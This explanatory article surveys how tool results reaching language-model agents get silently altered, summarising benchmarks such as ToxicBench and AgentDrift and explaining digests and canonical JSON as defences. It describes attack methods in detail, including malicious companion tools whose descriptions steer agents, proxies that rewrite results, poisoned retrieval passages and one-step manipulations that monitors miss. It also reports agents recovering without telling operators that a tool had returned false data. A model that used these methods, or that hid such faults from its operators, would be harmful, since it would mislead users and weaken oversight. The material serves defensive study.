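# Checking the integrity of data that tools return to language models

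## What counts as silently altered tool data, and where can the alteration happen?

A large language model produces text in reply to text. Without tools, it can draw only on its training and what the user typed, so it has no access to this morning's share price or the accounts a company published last week. Developers therefore connect models to tools such as search engines, databases, market feeds and document stores. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and gives its inputs. The software around the model, called the runtime, executes the call and places whatever comes back, the tool result, in the model's input. An agent is a language model that makes several such calls to complete a task.

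Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) applies the same idea to documents. A developer splits the documents into passages and indexes them for search. For each question, the runtime fetches the passages that match it best, and the model uses them to answer.

The tool often runs on someone else's server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for finding and calling such tools. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host application runs one or more clients, which exchange messages with the servers. A diagram in the earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2025), shows the model selecting a tool, the client sending the call to the server, the server returning a result, and the client passing the result to the model. In the worked example in Model Context Protocol (2026), a request to a weather tool gives the location as New York, and the response contains a line of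 text, 72°F and partly cloudy, and a field named isError with the value false. That value shows that the tool ran without failing, but not whether the temperature in New York was actually 72°F.

A fictional company's official filing with a securities regulator gives quarterly revenue of $540 million. A user asks an agent for the figure, and the agent calls a financial-data tool, which returns $450 million. The value is in the right field, with the right currency, and `isError` is false. The server may have declared an output schema, a formal description of the shape of its results, and the Model Context Protocol documentation calls for structured results to conform to that schema. This result conforms because the schema requires a number and the tool returned one.

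A silent alteration is a change to a tool result that leaves its format valid and raises no error. The term covers both attacks and faults, because the model receives the same wrong data either way. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) write the correct output of a tool *f* with input *x* as *o* = *f*(*x*), and what the model receives instead as *õ* = *P*(*f*, *x*, *o*; *θ*), where *P* is the altering step and *θ* its settings. They count the change as silent when *õ* keeps the expected interface, reports success and stays relevant enough to support a plausible answer. In their example, store B has the highest revenue, $450,000, but the altered result attributes it to store A. A check that the amount falls in a reasonable range would pass, since only the store label has changed.

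*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), an experiment that injects faults into agents' tool calls, contrasts silent corruption with ordinary breakdowns. A timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter gives the agent an error message. Silent corruption changes a number by 20 to 60 percent, drops a list element or replaces a field, but the call still succeeds. The fall from 540 to 450 is just under 17 percent, smaller than any of those numerical changes.

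An agent usually uses the number a tool returns in later steps. If revenue a year earlier was $500 million, the filing implies growth of 8 percent but the altered result implies a decline of 10 percent, and the agent may then use that decline in a valuation. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce agents, examines how one plausible wrong value passes through later tool calls into the final output.

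*The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, argues that trust in agents should rest more on integrity controls at every level of the system than on how intelligent or efficient the system is. Its reason is that agents will execute transactions and operate infrastructure with less and less human oversight, and an autonomous system may miss signs of corrupted data that a person might notice, and so multiply the damage.

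### Where the figure can change

Any step that brings the $540 million figure to the model can change it to $450 million, by accident or on purpose. The company files the figure with a regulator, and a data vendor copies it from the regulator's register into its own database. The tool server looks it up in that database and sends a response through any gateways in between. The agent may then run a second tool on the response before the runtime writes it into the model's input.

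An intruder or insider with write access to the register could edit the record at its source. A failing disk or a botched database migration could also alter it. Schneier on Security cites a damaged database file that forced the US Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing flights in 2023. A change to the stored record persists, and everyone who requests the record receives the altered version. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents, uses both persistent database edits and overrides of responses at the boundary of an API, the interface through which one program queries another. An override can affect only agents whose calls cross that boundary.

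Many tools read a vendor's copy or a search index and never query the register. The copy may be wrong by accident, because the vendor's software read the figure from the previous quarter's column or has not refreshed since the company amended its filing. Someone with access to the copy can also edit it deliberately. In RAG, an attacker can add a poisoned passage, which is text written to make the model give a false answer, without changing the original.

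The operator of the tool server can return any number, to everyone or only to chosen customers, and a website can serve agents a different page from the one people see. Faults at this stage look common, at least in one field. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports tests in which the team sent requests with small, plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. One such mistake was the filter organism=human where NCBI, a US biomedical data service, expects human[orgn]. Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success status. The worst such count was 691 times too large. Three dropped a filter whose value contained a typing error. Of the 14 whose page limits the team could test, six returned fewer records than requested, again without an error. In all,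 11 of the 15 showed at least one of these faults. That share may not hold for commercial market feeds, because these are research databases and the team was looking for weak spots.

If the agent writes "quarter" where the server uses "period", the server may ignore the condition and return the first record it finds, which could be another quarter's $450 million. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling exceptions in agent workflows, mentions a similar real error, in which a tool garbled a query for publications from 2020 and returned ones from 2024. In both cases the stored values are unchanged, but the result differs from what a correct server would have returned.

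An intermediary, such as a proxy, a gateway or a caching service, may sit between the server and the agent. Encrypting the connection does not help against an intermediary that decrypts the traffic to handle it. Tao and Yin built their test bed around such a proxy, which runs the real tool, logs the genuine result and shows the agent an edited one, while the source tables stay unchanged. A fault can have the same effect, as when a cache keeps serving last quarter's response after the new filing is out.

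Another tool in the same agent can also alter the data. Developers commonly give an agent many tools, many of them written by strangers, and the model chooses among them by their descriptions. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026; first preprint 2025) showed how a malicious tool can exploit this. The malicious tool's description offers a service that complements a popular tool, such as preparing its input or validating its output, so the model calls the malicious tool just before or after the popular one.

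A malicious tool that runs after the genuine tool can change its result. One of the team's demonstration tools, FinancialsDataValidator, is described as checking stock data for consistency and correct formatting, but it raises the stock price by 10 percent. A malicious tool that runs first can change the genuine tool's input. In one test run, it replaced Netflix's ticker symbol with Nike's, so the stock tool looked up the wrong company.

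To find out how many real tools were vulnerable to this, the team built a scanner named Chord. For each target tool, a language model (GPT-4o by default) writes malicious companion tools. A test agent then does five different tasks that need the target, once with a companion meant to run before it and once with a companion meant to run after it. The team collected 281 tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex repositories, two widely used kits for building agents, and could set up and run 66 of them.

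| Kit | Tools tested | Agent called the malicious companion | Companion polluted the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 | 22 |
| LlamaIndex | 29 | 23 | 23 |
| Both | 66 | 50 | 45 |

The scoring favours the attacker, since one success in five rounds was enough to put a tool on the list. About half of the polluted tools failed in two rounds or more. The experiment also starts with the malicious tool already in the pool. An attacker would first have to get it there, which is easier because developers import tools in bundles and some repositories have no vetting.

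With GPT-4o, agents called the companion in 75.2 percent of attempts when it was meant to run first and in 42.4 percent when it was meant to run second. With the smaller Llama-4-Scout, the rates were 25.9 and 13.5 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker reasoning, since the smaller model often misunderstood the intended order of the tools. If they are right, more capable models are easier to manipulate in this way, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the study has no figures for models from late 2026.

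A legitimate companion tool can cause the same damage by accident. For example, a formatting tool might have a rounding bug or strip a minus sign.

The runtime is the last place where tool data can be altered before it reaches the model. A compromised software library there could rewrite results, and an ordinary bug could cut off a long result or attach the answer of one call to another. Schneier on Security describes a broadly similar mix-up, the 2023 ChatGPT bug that showed users other people's conversations. Earlier checks do not cover errors introduced in the runtime, so it makes sense that Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model.

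### Unchanged, authentic, current, true

Someone who asks whether the returned figure is "right" may have any of four properties in mind, and they come apart.

Data have integrity if they have not changed since they were issued. *Integrity* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes data that nobody has altered "in an unauthorized manner". One of the definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers both accidental and deliberate changes. If a gateway changes the filed $540 million to $450 million, the data have lost their integrity, whatever the reason.

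Authenticity means that the named source issued the data. Suppose someone forges a company's filing and the tool delivers it unchanged. The filing has integrity but not authenticity, because the company never issued it.

Freshness means the data are current. The company might first have reported $450 million, found an error and filed an amendment with $540 million. If a tool returns the original filing, the document is genuine and unaltered but out of date.

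The last property is truth. If the company really took in $450 million but its managers inflated the filing to $540 million, a tool that returns $540 million delivers a figure that is unchanged, authentic and current, but false. Inspecting the path can't uncover this, because the figure was false before it entered the path. If a gateway then corrupted 540 into 450, the model would receive the true figure by accident, but the result would still be altered.

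All four properties apply to a whole statement (this company, this quarter, this currency, this amount), not to a number alone. For example, every digit in Tao and Yin's result was genuine, even though the stores were swapped. Authors also differ in how they use "integrity". Schneier on Security extends it to cover accuracy and lists the faulty sensor data behind the Boeing 737 MAX crash as an integrity failure. Under the narrower definition, that is a failure of truth, because the sensor data were false from the start.

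### Prompt injection and hallucination

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in data that a model will read, such as a line on a web page telling the model to forward the user's e-mail. The altered revenue figure contains no instruction, so the agent keeps pursuing the user's goal but uses a wrong number. Tao and Yin make the same distinction between prompt injection and altered data.

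The difference matters in practice because defences against injection look for commands, and the polluted data contain none. In the preprint of their study, Li and colleagues ran a prompt-injection detector on the output of their polluting tools, and the detector classified most of it as safe. The few alarms came from a tool that returned regular expressions, whose special characters confused the detector. Li and colleagues still class their attack as a whole as a kind of prompt injection, because the crafted tool descriptions steer the model's choice of tools.

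Hallucination is the model's own error. If the runtime's log shows that the model received $540 million but wrote $450 million, the model misreported the data. If the log shows $450 million, the model accurately reported what it received. Tao and Yin therefore score separately whether the returned data support an answer and whether the answer is correct according to the source data. An answer based on the altered revenue figure passes the first test but fails the second.

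Some authors also use "hallucination" for faulty calls. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), a study of how stable tool-using agents are, uses "tool hallucination" to cover choosing the wrong tool, leaving a parameter empty, and giving a wrong parameter name or value. It tests attacks placed in tool responses separately. In practice, a single call can involve both a mistake by the model and a misleading response from the tool. For example, if a model misnames a filter and the server ignores it, the server returns a plausible number when it should have returned an error message.

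An agent that passes on the $450 million figure is also not necessarily lying. *AgentDecept* does not treat reliance on a corrupted response as sufficient evidence of deception if the response looked reliable and the agent had no way of knowing better. The assessment changes when there is a visible clue. In one of its test cases, the user requests a monthly Amazon Prime subscription and the response labels the membership monthly, but a warning shows a yearly debit of $140. An agent reporting this faithfully would mention that the billing period is unresolved.

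## Do language models notice false tool output, and does telling them to check help?

If a tool returns revenue of $450 million when the company's filing lists $540 million, the agent gets no error message. It can catch the mistake only by comparing the figure with something else, such as the approximate revenue it might know from training or the result of a second call to the tool. A developer can also add a line to the agent's instructions telling it to verify what tools return, a natural first thing to try because it takes almost no effort.

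*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested five models with a broken calculator. Each prompt contained one of 300 arithmetic problems with three integers and two operators, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and a false result presented as the calculator's output. The false result had a wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign. The models often copied it and invented a justification, and accuracy fell by up to 47 percent below what they achieved without a calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong recovered much of the loss. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5 from 46 to 81 percent correct and Command-R from 29 to 42 percent.

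However, these models could already do the sums themselves, so the warning only had to prompt them to do so. A model can't work out a company's revenue for last quarter by reasoning alone.

A model that knows the right answer may still abandon it when a supplied text contradicts it. *ClashEval* (2024) gave models texts with wrong answers to questions they would have answered correctly on their own. GPT-4o went with the text in 61 percent of these cases, and that year's Claude Opus in 31 percent. When the text was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both models kept their own answer only about 4 percent of the time. Deferring to the text is therefore a good habit as long as the text is usually right, and it's hard to train away without losing that benefit.

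More recent models still accept false tool output. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images. In 309 sampled cases, the agent had the right answer before the call and the tool was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them, or 13.9 percent. In a separate test, a tool falsely reported that an object in the picture was absent. The agent's belief that the object was present fell sharply, and a prompt encouraging scepticism only partly restored it, even though the agent could see the picture.

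### ToxicBench

Most of the tables in Tao and Yin's benchmark, ToxicBench, are invented, so the model can't recall the correct values from memory. It can still look them up in the rows, because the proxy leaves the source tables intact.

Each task runs twice with the same question, data, model and agent framework, once with clean tool results and once with an altered one. The difference in success measures the effect of the alteration. The tables cover subjects such as sales, advertising campaigns, inventory and clinics, and have only 4 to 12 rows for the numerical tasks and 3 to 6 for the others.

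Some alterations change a calculation. The proxy may multiply a total by some factor, reverse the sign of a growth rate, invert a ratio, divide by the wrong denominator, leave out a filter or convert units wrongly. Other alterations change what a value refers to. The proxy may swap two labels, the treatment and control groups, or the meanings of two columns. It may also supply an outdated data dictionary or return rows that look relevant but support the wrong conclusion.

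Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three common agent frameworks. The last column of the table gives the share of runs in which the agent adopted the false answer without mentioning a problem or gathering new evidence, counting only runs in which an altered result reached the agent.

| Framework | Success, clean | Success, altered | Runs the alteration reached | False answer adopted unchecked |
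|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 86% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 74% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 86% | 27% |

Success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. These figures understate the harm each alteration does, because they include runs in which the agent never made a call the proxy was set to edit.

The choice of model made a large difference. On a smaller set of 34 numerical tasks, averaged over the three frameworks, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 99 percent with clean data, so testing on clean data alone would not have shown a difference between them. With false data, GPT-5.4-mini fell to 49 percent and Claude to 78. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, fell from 86 to 53. The losses were smaller on the 24 tasks about labels and meanings, where Claude fell from 94 to 85 percent and GPT-5.4-mini from 100 to 65.

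Tao and Yin planted every error and chose tasks to cover many kinds of error, without trying to match how often each kind occurs in practice, so these percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong. Real tables are also much larger than six rows, which could make rechecking harder.

### Why a swapped label passes

When the proxy attributes store B's $450,000 to store A, the amount still passes any plausibility check because it is a real figure from the table. Recomputing the highest revenue would also give $450,000. The error is visible only in the table row that lists the amount under store B.

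One recorded run shows the same thing in a comparison of two groups. The tool returned "Control-0.145" when the source supported "Treatment-0.145". An agent without special instructions repeated the false label, while one whose checklist included matching values to their labels reread the rows and corrected it.

Across nine combinations of model and framework, agents adopted a swapped label unchecked in 55 percent of the runs where it reached them, and gathered fresh evidence in only 21 percent. They did no better with totals that the proxy had multiplied by a factor, adopting 62 percent of them unchecked, even though recomputing the total would have exposed the error. They were more careful with outdated metadata, gathering fresh evidence in 67 percent of those runs. Ordinary software also has trouble with plausible content. The automatic detector in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) caught 25 of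 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 faults inside plausible text.

### Does an instruction to check beat simply trying again?

If an agent does better after a developer tells it to check, the improvement may come from the instruction itself or from the second chance at the task that checking gives it. Tao and Yin separated these effects by comparing four protocols on the 118 tasks, all with Claude Haiku 4.5 in LangGraph.

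The base protocol is a single ordinary attempt. In the plain retry, the agent does the task twice without seeing its first answer the second time, and the system returns the second answer. With the verification prompt, the agent sees its first answer on the second attempt as an untrusted claim and is told to check it against the source data. The checklist prompt does the same but adds a list of things to check in both attempts, including ranges, filters, units, denominators, timestamps and whether each value belongs to the right label.

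| Protocol | Success, altered | Success, clean | Mean time per altered run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 89% | 99% | 16.9 s |
| Plain retry | 100% | 99% | 35.9 s |
| Verification prompt | 90% | 92% | 33.6 s |
| Checklist prompt | 97% | 98% | 39.8 s |

The plain retry did best, without any instruction to be suspicious, probably because of how the test was designed. The proxy altered only the first eligible result across both attempts, so every later call returned clean data. An agent that started over would usually get the right value by requesting it again.

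Tao and Yin don't credit the whole gain to the later clean data, and a follow-up test with 16 tasks was inconclusive. They fixed some faults in the altering software and let the proxy alter data again in the second attempt. The plain retry then solved 15 tasks instead of 16, and the checklist prompt 13 instead of 16. These drops fit the explanation that clean data had helped, but they are small enough to be chance. A single base attempt also solved all 16 tasks, so a retry couldn't improve on it.

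The verification prompt's score of 90 percent probably understates its accuracy. It scored almost as low on clean data, so the alterations can't explain most of its shortfall. The automatic scorer appears to explain part of it. Two people judged a separate set of 20 altered tasks and counted all 20 of the verification prompt's answers as correct, while the scorer had accepted 16. On that set, the verification prompt tied with the plain retry. The checklist prompt scored 2.5 points below the retry, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

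In the comparison, the instructions had no measurable advantage over a plain retry. All three two-attempt protocols took about twice as long as the base. Tao and Yin also tried a version that withholds the answer when two attempts disagree. On 20 numerical tasks, it never adopted a false answer unchecked, but it succeeded on only 65 percent of clean runs.

### When the follow-up checks are false too

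Retrying works well for a one-time fault, such as the runtime attaching a result to the wrong call. It helps little with a stale cache or an edited database record, which will return $450 million on every call.

To test lasting faults, Tao and Yin had the proxy alter each eligible result with a probability of 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. They ran the three two-attempt protocols on 131 tasks (the original 118 plus 13 that require combining tables), for a total of 1,572 runs. The alterations reached 1,054 of these runs. In 101 runs, the agent made a relevant new check after seeing false data but still adopted the false answer.

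In 78 of the 101 runs, every relevant follow-up check also returned altered data, so checking gave the agent nothing better to go on. The other 23 runs each included at least one unaltered check, but the scoring software could find the correct answer among the evidence in only one of them, so they give little indication that agents ignored good evidence. An unaltered result may not contain what the agent needs, for instance if the check reads the wrong rows.

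When the proxy altered every eligible result, no agent adopted the false answer without checking. Depending on the protocol and the group of tasks, agents made a fresh check in 90 to 100 percent of affected runs, but 3 to 38 percent of affected runs still ended in the false answer. An operator who monitored only whether agents checked would have seen little wrong. The 38 percent comes from the group of 13 tasks, so it represents about five runs.

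Some of the alterations in these experiments didn't work as intended. An audit of 3,319 recorded alterations flagged 204, mostly because the software had changed the first number it found instead of the one that mattered. Leaving out the flagged alterations doesn't remove any of the 101 cases.

### Clean evidence or none

Tao and Yin ran a more tightly controlled experiment to isolate the effect of the evidence. They wrote 24 questions about three public tables, covering penguin measurements, car fuel economy and hourly bicycle rentals. The largest table has 17,379 rows, so the experiment also answers part of the objection about tiny tables. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the result of a fixed calculation, such as a mean, with the value given once as a number and twice as text in slightly different formats.

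With clean results, the model answered all 24 questions correctly. When the experimenters altered only the number and left the two text copies unchanged, it answered 20 correctly. When they altered all three copies to the same false value, it answered none correctly. An alteration that leaves a correct copy in place can make a model look much more resistant to false data than it is. This could also have happened in the main ToxicBench runs, but Tao and Yin can't tell how often.

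The experimenters then gave the model a second chance after each of the 24 attempts that had ended in a false answer. The model either reviewed the whole record of its first attempt or started again with only the original question. In both cases, the experimenters supplied a fresh result for the same calculation, clean or altered, and ran each combination twice per question.

| Second attempt | Fresh result clean | Fresh result altered |
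|---|---|---|
| Started again from scratch | 48 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |
| Reviewed the first attempt | 47 of 48 correct | 0 of 48 correct |

Although the false answer was in the model's context during the review, the model dropped it almost every time it saw clean data. The one failure was a run that used up its six allowed requests paging through raw rows.

The zeros are more worrying, because every prompt in those runs carried a general warning that tool outputs might be inaccurate, and the correct data were still available. The proxy left the raw rows and all other calculations alone, so the model could have checked a suspicious mean, for example, by asking for the sum and the count and dividing one by the other. It made no successful query of this kind in the runs with altered results, but did so in 10 of the 48 reviews with clean results. The experiment may have discouraged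 these queries by giving the model a fresh result, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would make them on its own.

This is much worse than the result with the broken calculator, where a similar warning nearly doubled one model's accuracy. A model that doubts a product of two numbers can multiply them itself. Here, it would have had to think of a different query and then trust its answer over the one it had just received twice. For the revenue figure, the equivalent would be to check the company's filing instead of asking the vendor's tool again.

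### Why another study found that most agents recover

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, seems at first to give a more favourable picture. The researchers took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They replaced one tool result on which the answer depended, then let the agent continue with unaltered results from its tools. They ran 3,175 of these tests, using three models and six kinds of change.

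The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5 percent of the judged runs. But in 54.8 percent of all judged runs, it did so without acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong, so it both recovered and told the user in only about a third. Silent recovery is fine for the user, but it leaves the operator unaware that a tool returned false data, which the operator may go on serving to others.

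The two studies are more similar than they appear. ToxicBench's base protocol also leaves later calls clean, and under it Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 89 percent of altered runs with a single attempt. The GPT model succeeded in only 59 to 67 percent under the same conditions, so part of the gap between the studies comes from the choice of models. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* found a similar spread between models. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the kind of change, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78 percent.

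Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the rest. An agent that needs facts from two or three articles has to keep searching anyway, so it may find the correct information without doubting the false passage, whereas a question about which store has the highest revenue may take only one call. On ToxicBench's numerical tasks, Claude Haiku gathered fresh evidence in only 3 percent of the affected single-attempt runs. The models may also remember facts from Wikipedia, which they can't do for an invented store. The HotpotQA experiment also included only questions that the agent had already managed to answer, which makes recovery more likely.

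If this is right, the 87.5 percent applies to agents that get one wrong result among many good ones, and not to agents querying a vendor whose database holds the wrong figure.

In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually missed wrong evidence that read fluently, which is the kind of error that matters most here. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* likewise found that agents had the most trouble with silent faults.

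### Noticing the error and using it anyway

In the experiments so far, agents recovered from false tool output only when they also had clean data. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) studied financial advice agents that received false market data at every step and had little besides their own knowledge to check it against. A later version of the paper, *Sell Me This Stock*, adds an eighth model and tests several forms of self-checking.

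The team replayed 23-turn conversations with 10 users. At each turn, the agent looked up market data and news and recommended three to five stocks from a list of ten. Each stock had a risk score *r* from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). In the manipulated sessions, the tool reported 6 − *r* instead, so Tesla, with a true score of 5, appeared to be among the safest choices. The team also adjusted the volatility figures to match, added misleading headlines and inserted a high-risk fund labelled as safe.

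The team set a maximum risk score for each user, such as 2 for someone with a low tolerance for risk. In the manipulated sessions, 65 to 99 percent of turns, depending on the model, included at least one stock above the user's limit.

That range makes the effect look larger than it was. In the seven-model version, 46 to 78 percent of turns in clean sessions already broke the limit. A turn counts if even one recommended stock is too risky, which can easily happen when a list of three to five is drawn from only ten stocks. The severity measure, which averages how far the riskiest recommendation exceeded the limit, is a better guide. It did rise, but only by 0.13 to 0.48 points on the five-point scale.

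A standard quality score barely reflected the change, falling from 0.744 to 0.723 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score compares the agent's ranking with an expert ranking that is the same for every user, so a risky stock can score as well as a safe one.

The agents hardly ever objected to the manipulated data. When they cited a risk score, they repeated the manipulated value 80 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues examined 1,563 manipulated turns for language that questioned the data's reliability and found none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the reversed scores in about five of its 230 turns, but it accepted the tool's numbers over its own knowledge and kept its recommendations.

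More capable models may not solve this. In Wu and colleagues' data, the share of unsuitable turns rose from 65 percent for the small Qwen2.5-7B to 93 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ability to follow tool data faithfully, which makes a model a good agent, also makes it follow false data. But their models differ in both size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. In ToxicBench, the same Claude model resisted better than GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-35B. *When Tools Fail*, which introduced the ToolMaze benchmark, found that larger models cope better with faults, but that this ability grows 3.66 times more slowly with size than basic task performance.

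*Sell Me This Stock* reports two attempts to make the agent check itself. The first was a prompt to verify its own recommendation. This failed because the agent checked the recommendation against the same manipulated data. For example, recommending Tesla to a cautious investor is consistent with a table that lists Tesla as low risk.

The second compared the tool's data with what the model already knew about the stocks. For one frontier model, this comparison flagged the manipulation in 99 to 100 percent of turns. The recommendations were no more suitable overall, because the agent still recommended the stock after identifying the tampering.

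Some evidence points to the same gap inside the models. The team examined Gemma 3 12B with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. Some features responded differently to deliberately reversed data than to randomly shuffled data, so the network's internal activity reflected something about the manipulation. Intervening directly on that activity recovered less than 6 percent of the lost suitability.

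Comparing tool output with outside data worked better for detection but still missed some attacks. Wu and colleagues compared the reported risk scores with reference scores and caught every full reversal. When they limited the changes to one step on the scale, none of their monitors raised an alarm, yet the recommendations still drifted 61 percent as far as under the full attack. The monitors also missed misleading headlines, because these changed no numbers.

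Wu and colleagues conclude that a safe system needs to check suitability against a data source the agent can't influence. The case for an outside source is even stronger for the revenue figure, because a model may have learned in training that Tesla is a volatile stock, but it can't have learned the revenue in a filing that came out last week.

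## What can a checksum prove about a tool's answer?

A digest is the smallest outside reference for checking a tool's output. It is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from data. The digest changes when the data change, so anyone who has the digest of the correct data can test a copy without a second copy to compare it with.

For the company's filing with revenue of $540 million, the check works like this:

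1. Someone who has the correct filing runs its bytes through a public function and records the output. This is the reference digest.
2. The filing goes into storage or across a network.
3. The agent's runtime runs the bytes it received through the same function.
4. The runtime compares the two digests. If they differ, either the filing or the reference has changed. If they match and the function is a good one, the runtime has the same bytes that went in at step 1.

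A checksum shows only whether the data has changed since step 1. It doesn't show which field changed or whether someone changed it on purpose, and a filing that was already false or out of date at step 1 still passes.

### Accidental and deliberate changes

How much a match proves depends on the function. A simple checksum that adds up a number's digits gives 5 + 4 + 0 = 9 for the correct revenue and 4 + 5 + 0 = 9 for the false one, so it does not detect the swapped digits.

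CRC-32, a common error-detecting code, does much better. It treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying, and keeps the 32-bit remainder. It detects every error confined to a stretch of 32 bits or less. The change from 540 to 450 affects two neighbouring characters, or 16 bits, so CRC-32 always detects it when nothing else has changed. It misses random damage over a longer stretch about once in 4.3 billion cases.

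These odds apply only to accidental errors. CRC-32's arithmetic is predictable enough that an attacker who changes the revenue from 540 to 450 can calculate a second change that restores the original CRC-32 value. Four freely chosen bytes anywhere in the message are enough. In a text record, the attacker might need a few more because the characters have to be printable, but a free-text field such as a note has room for them.

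A cryptographic hash function is designed to stop an attacker from finding another input that matches a given digest. SHA-256, the usual choice, cuts the data into 64-byte blocks and mixes each one into a running 256-bit value over 64 rounds. Changing one character of the input changes about half the bits of the output, with no known exploitable pattern. In practice, an attacker can do no better than guess, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

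A provider who controls both versions of a document has an easier task, because any two inputs with the same digest will do. The provider could publish the digest of the harmless version and later substitute the other. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years on a machine that computed a billion billion digests per second. Researchers have produced matching pairs for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1.

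*RFC 9530*, Polli and Pardue's standard for sending digests with web traffic, makes the same distinction. It allows applications to use weak algorithms to guard against corruption, but prohibits their use where someone may be trying to deceive the receiver.

### Where the reference digest comes from

Even SHA-256 offers no protection if the attacker can also choose the reference digest. Suppose the tool server sends the revenue record and its digest together. A gateway that changes 540 to 450 can also replace the digest with one computed from the altered record. The runtime then computes the same digest from the record it receives, so it doesn't detect the change.

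The web standard defines a field, Content-Digest, in which a server can send the digest of a response. Polli and Pardue warn that an attacker on the path can replace or remove the digest. Removing it is even easier, since senders may leave the field out and recipients may ignore it. A runtime that relies on digests therefore needs its own rule to reject results that arrive without one.

A digest sent with the data can still reveal faults. If a faulty cache or gateway between two encrypted connections cuts off the end of a record, the original digest no longer matches. But the standard allows a server to send the digest after the content, so a runtime that passes content to the model as it arrives may have the model's answer before it can check the digest.

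A checksum can stop an attacker only if the reference value comes from somewhere the attacker can't write to. In 2021, a reference like this exposed a compromise at Codecov, whose software measures how much of a program's code its tests cover. Customers ran a Codecov script, the Bash Uploader, in their automated builds. According to *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, unauthorized changes to the script began on January 31, and the company discovered them on April 1. Codecov says a customer caught the problem by computing the script's SHA-256 digest and noticing that it differed from the one on GitHub, a separate code-hosting site.

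The attacker had changed the script but not the digest on GitHub, so for two months anyone could have detected the change with one command that compared the script against that digest. A checksum helps only if someone makes this comparison, and a runtime can make it on every download.

Storing digests in a different location from the data does not protect against an intruder who can change both. An intruder could do this with a single administrator account that controls the data vendor's database and the web page that lists its digests.

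### The same record, written differently

A digest covers bytes, and the same facts can be written in many ways. Tools usually return structured data as JSON, a text format that pairs names, or keys, with values. Here is the revenue record from two servers:

```
{"company":"Example Corp","quarter":"2026-Q2","revenue":540000000,"currency":"USD"}
{"currency":"USD", "revenue":540000000, "quarter":"2026-Q2", "company":"Example Corp"}
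```

Both lines contain the same facts, but the keys are in a different order and the second line has extra spaces. Their SHA-256 digests therefore differ, as they would if the revenue had changed. A runtime that compared the digests would raise a false alarm, and an operator who sees many false alarms will soon ignore them.

The remedy is a canonical form, one agreed way to write the data before hashing. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define one for JSON. A program that follows it does four things:

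- It removes all spaces and line breaks between elements.
- It writes numbers and text in one fixed style, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5.
- It sorts the keys of every object, including objects nested inside others, but leaves the order of lists alone.
- It encodes the result as UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes.

Both versions of the record then become the same line:

```
{"company":"Example Corp","currency":"USD","quarter":"2026-Q2","revenue":540000000}
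```

The servers can go on sending their data in whatever layout they like, since only the programs that compute the digests need the canonical form. It removes some differences and keeps others:

| Change to the record | Digest of the canonical form |
|---|---|
| Keys in another order | Same |
| Extra spaces | Same |
| Revenue written as 5.4e8 | Same |
| Revenue in quotation marks, as text | Different |
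| A new retrieval time | Different |
| Revenue of 450000000 | Different |

Many servers stamp each response with the time of the call or a request number. These volatile fields change the checksum on every call, even when the revenue stays the same. The standard has no general rule for them, but it does describe how to check a signed record. A signature can't cover itself, so the receiver removes the signature field, puts the rest into canonical form and checks the signature against that. A runtime can remove a retrieval time in the same way, provided that whoever computed the reference checksum also left it out.

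The digest also can't detect changes to any field left out of it. Developers can leave out the time of the call, but they have to include the filing date, or an attacker could relabel last year's filing as new. Leaving out the company or the quarter would be worse, because a digest of the amount alone would miss a swapped label like the one in Tao and Yin's store example. Developers should therefore fix the list of omitted fields in advance and never take it from the response they are checking.

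The developer also has to decide whether the order of a list matters, because the digest changes if a database returns the same rows in a different order. Order matters for search results, since it is a ranking. For a plain set of records, the developer has to sort the rows before hashing.

Software can also break the canonical form without anyone noticing. Rundgren and colleagues show a JSON reader that converts a timestamp into an internal date and writes it back with three extra digits, changing 07:45:10Z to 07:45:10.000Z. This changes the digest even though the time is the same. Rundgren and colleagues require programs to keep such text exactly as it arrived and convert it later.

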